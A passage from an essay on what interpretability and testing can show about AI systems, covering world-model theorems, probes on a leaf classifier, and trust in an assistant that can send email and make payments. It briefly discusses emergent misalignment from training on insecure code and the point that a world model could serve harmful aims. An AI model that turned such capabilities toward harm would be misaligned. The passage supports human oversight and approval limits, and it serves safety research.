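Nayebi and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* both extended the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi also set a condition on average performance instead of on every goal. Suppose two situations look the same now but have different histories, and the agent must bet on whether an event will happen. The event is 90% likely after one history and 10% likely after the other. An agent that remembers which history occurred wins 90% of its bets, and one that has forgotten wins 50%. If an agent falls only 4 percentage points short of the best average, it can have forgotten the history in at most a tenth of such cases.

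When part of the world is hidden, though, different rules can produce the same observations. We can then infer only that the agent distinguishes between the consequences its tasks depend on. We also don't learn how the network encodes the information. Nayebi proves that two agents with minimal solutions to the same tasks must have matching internal states. If the agents can have any architecture, the mapping between these states may be arbitrarily complicated, but Nayebi reports that in modern deep networks it is at most linear.

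The more serious limit for safety is that a world model can serve any aim. An agent that can predict the results of its actions could use those predictions to avoid harm or to cause it.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The farmers can reasonably trust their leaf classifier if it does well on a large test with recent photographs, repeated whenever the crops or cameras change. If the classifier makes a mistake, the damage is limited and someone will probably notice. A probe can help the developers choose an encoder because it shows which distinctions a new classifier can use, but it doesn't guarantee how the finished system will behave. To claim that the system relies on spots and ignores the background, the developers would need to change the spots and the background separately and see whether the answer changes.

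An assistant that can send email and make payments is a harder case. A good test record supports trust in its ordinary work, and success on many long tasks suggests that it can foresee the consequences of what it does. Neither shows how it will behave on a rare request or after further fine-tuning. Examining its neurons and activations can reveal a problem, and finding the same problem with several methods would be a good reason to stop using the assistant. Finding no problem is weaker evidence, since the tools miss things. For now, much of the trust in such an assistant has to come from limits on what it may do without approval.

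A theory of transfer would also let developers reason about inputs and training runs that nobody has tried. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. With a good theory, developers could have worked out beforehand which features training on the insecure code would strengthen and which other answers depend on those features. The prediction from earlier activations by Zhang and colleagues is a small advance in this direction. So is the theorem on subliminal learning, which covers every possible input but applies only to small training steps from a shared starting point.

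Such a theory would also make ordinary tests more informative. If we knew that a model's answers about code and about medicine depended on the same feature, a failure in one would suggest that the other might also fail. Testers could then choose a few hundred questions that cover all the features that matter, instead of hoping that a million random questions cover them.
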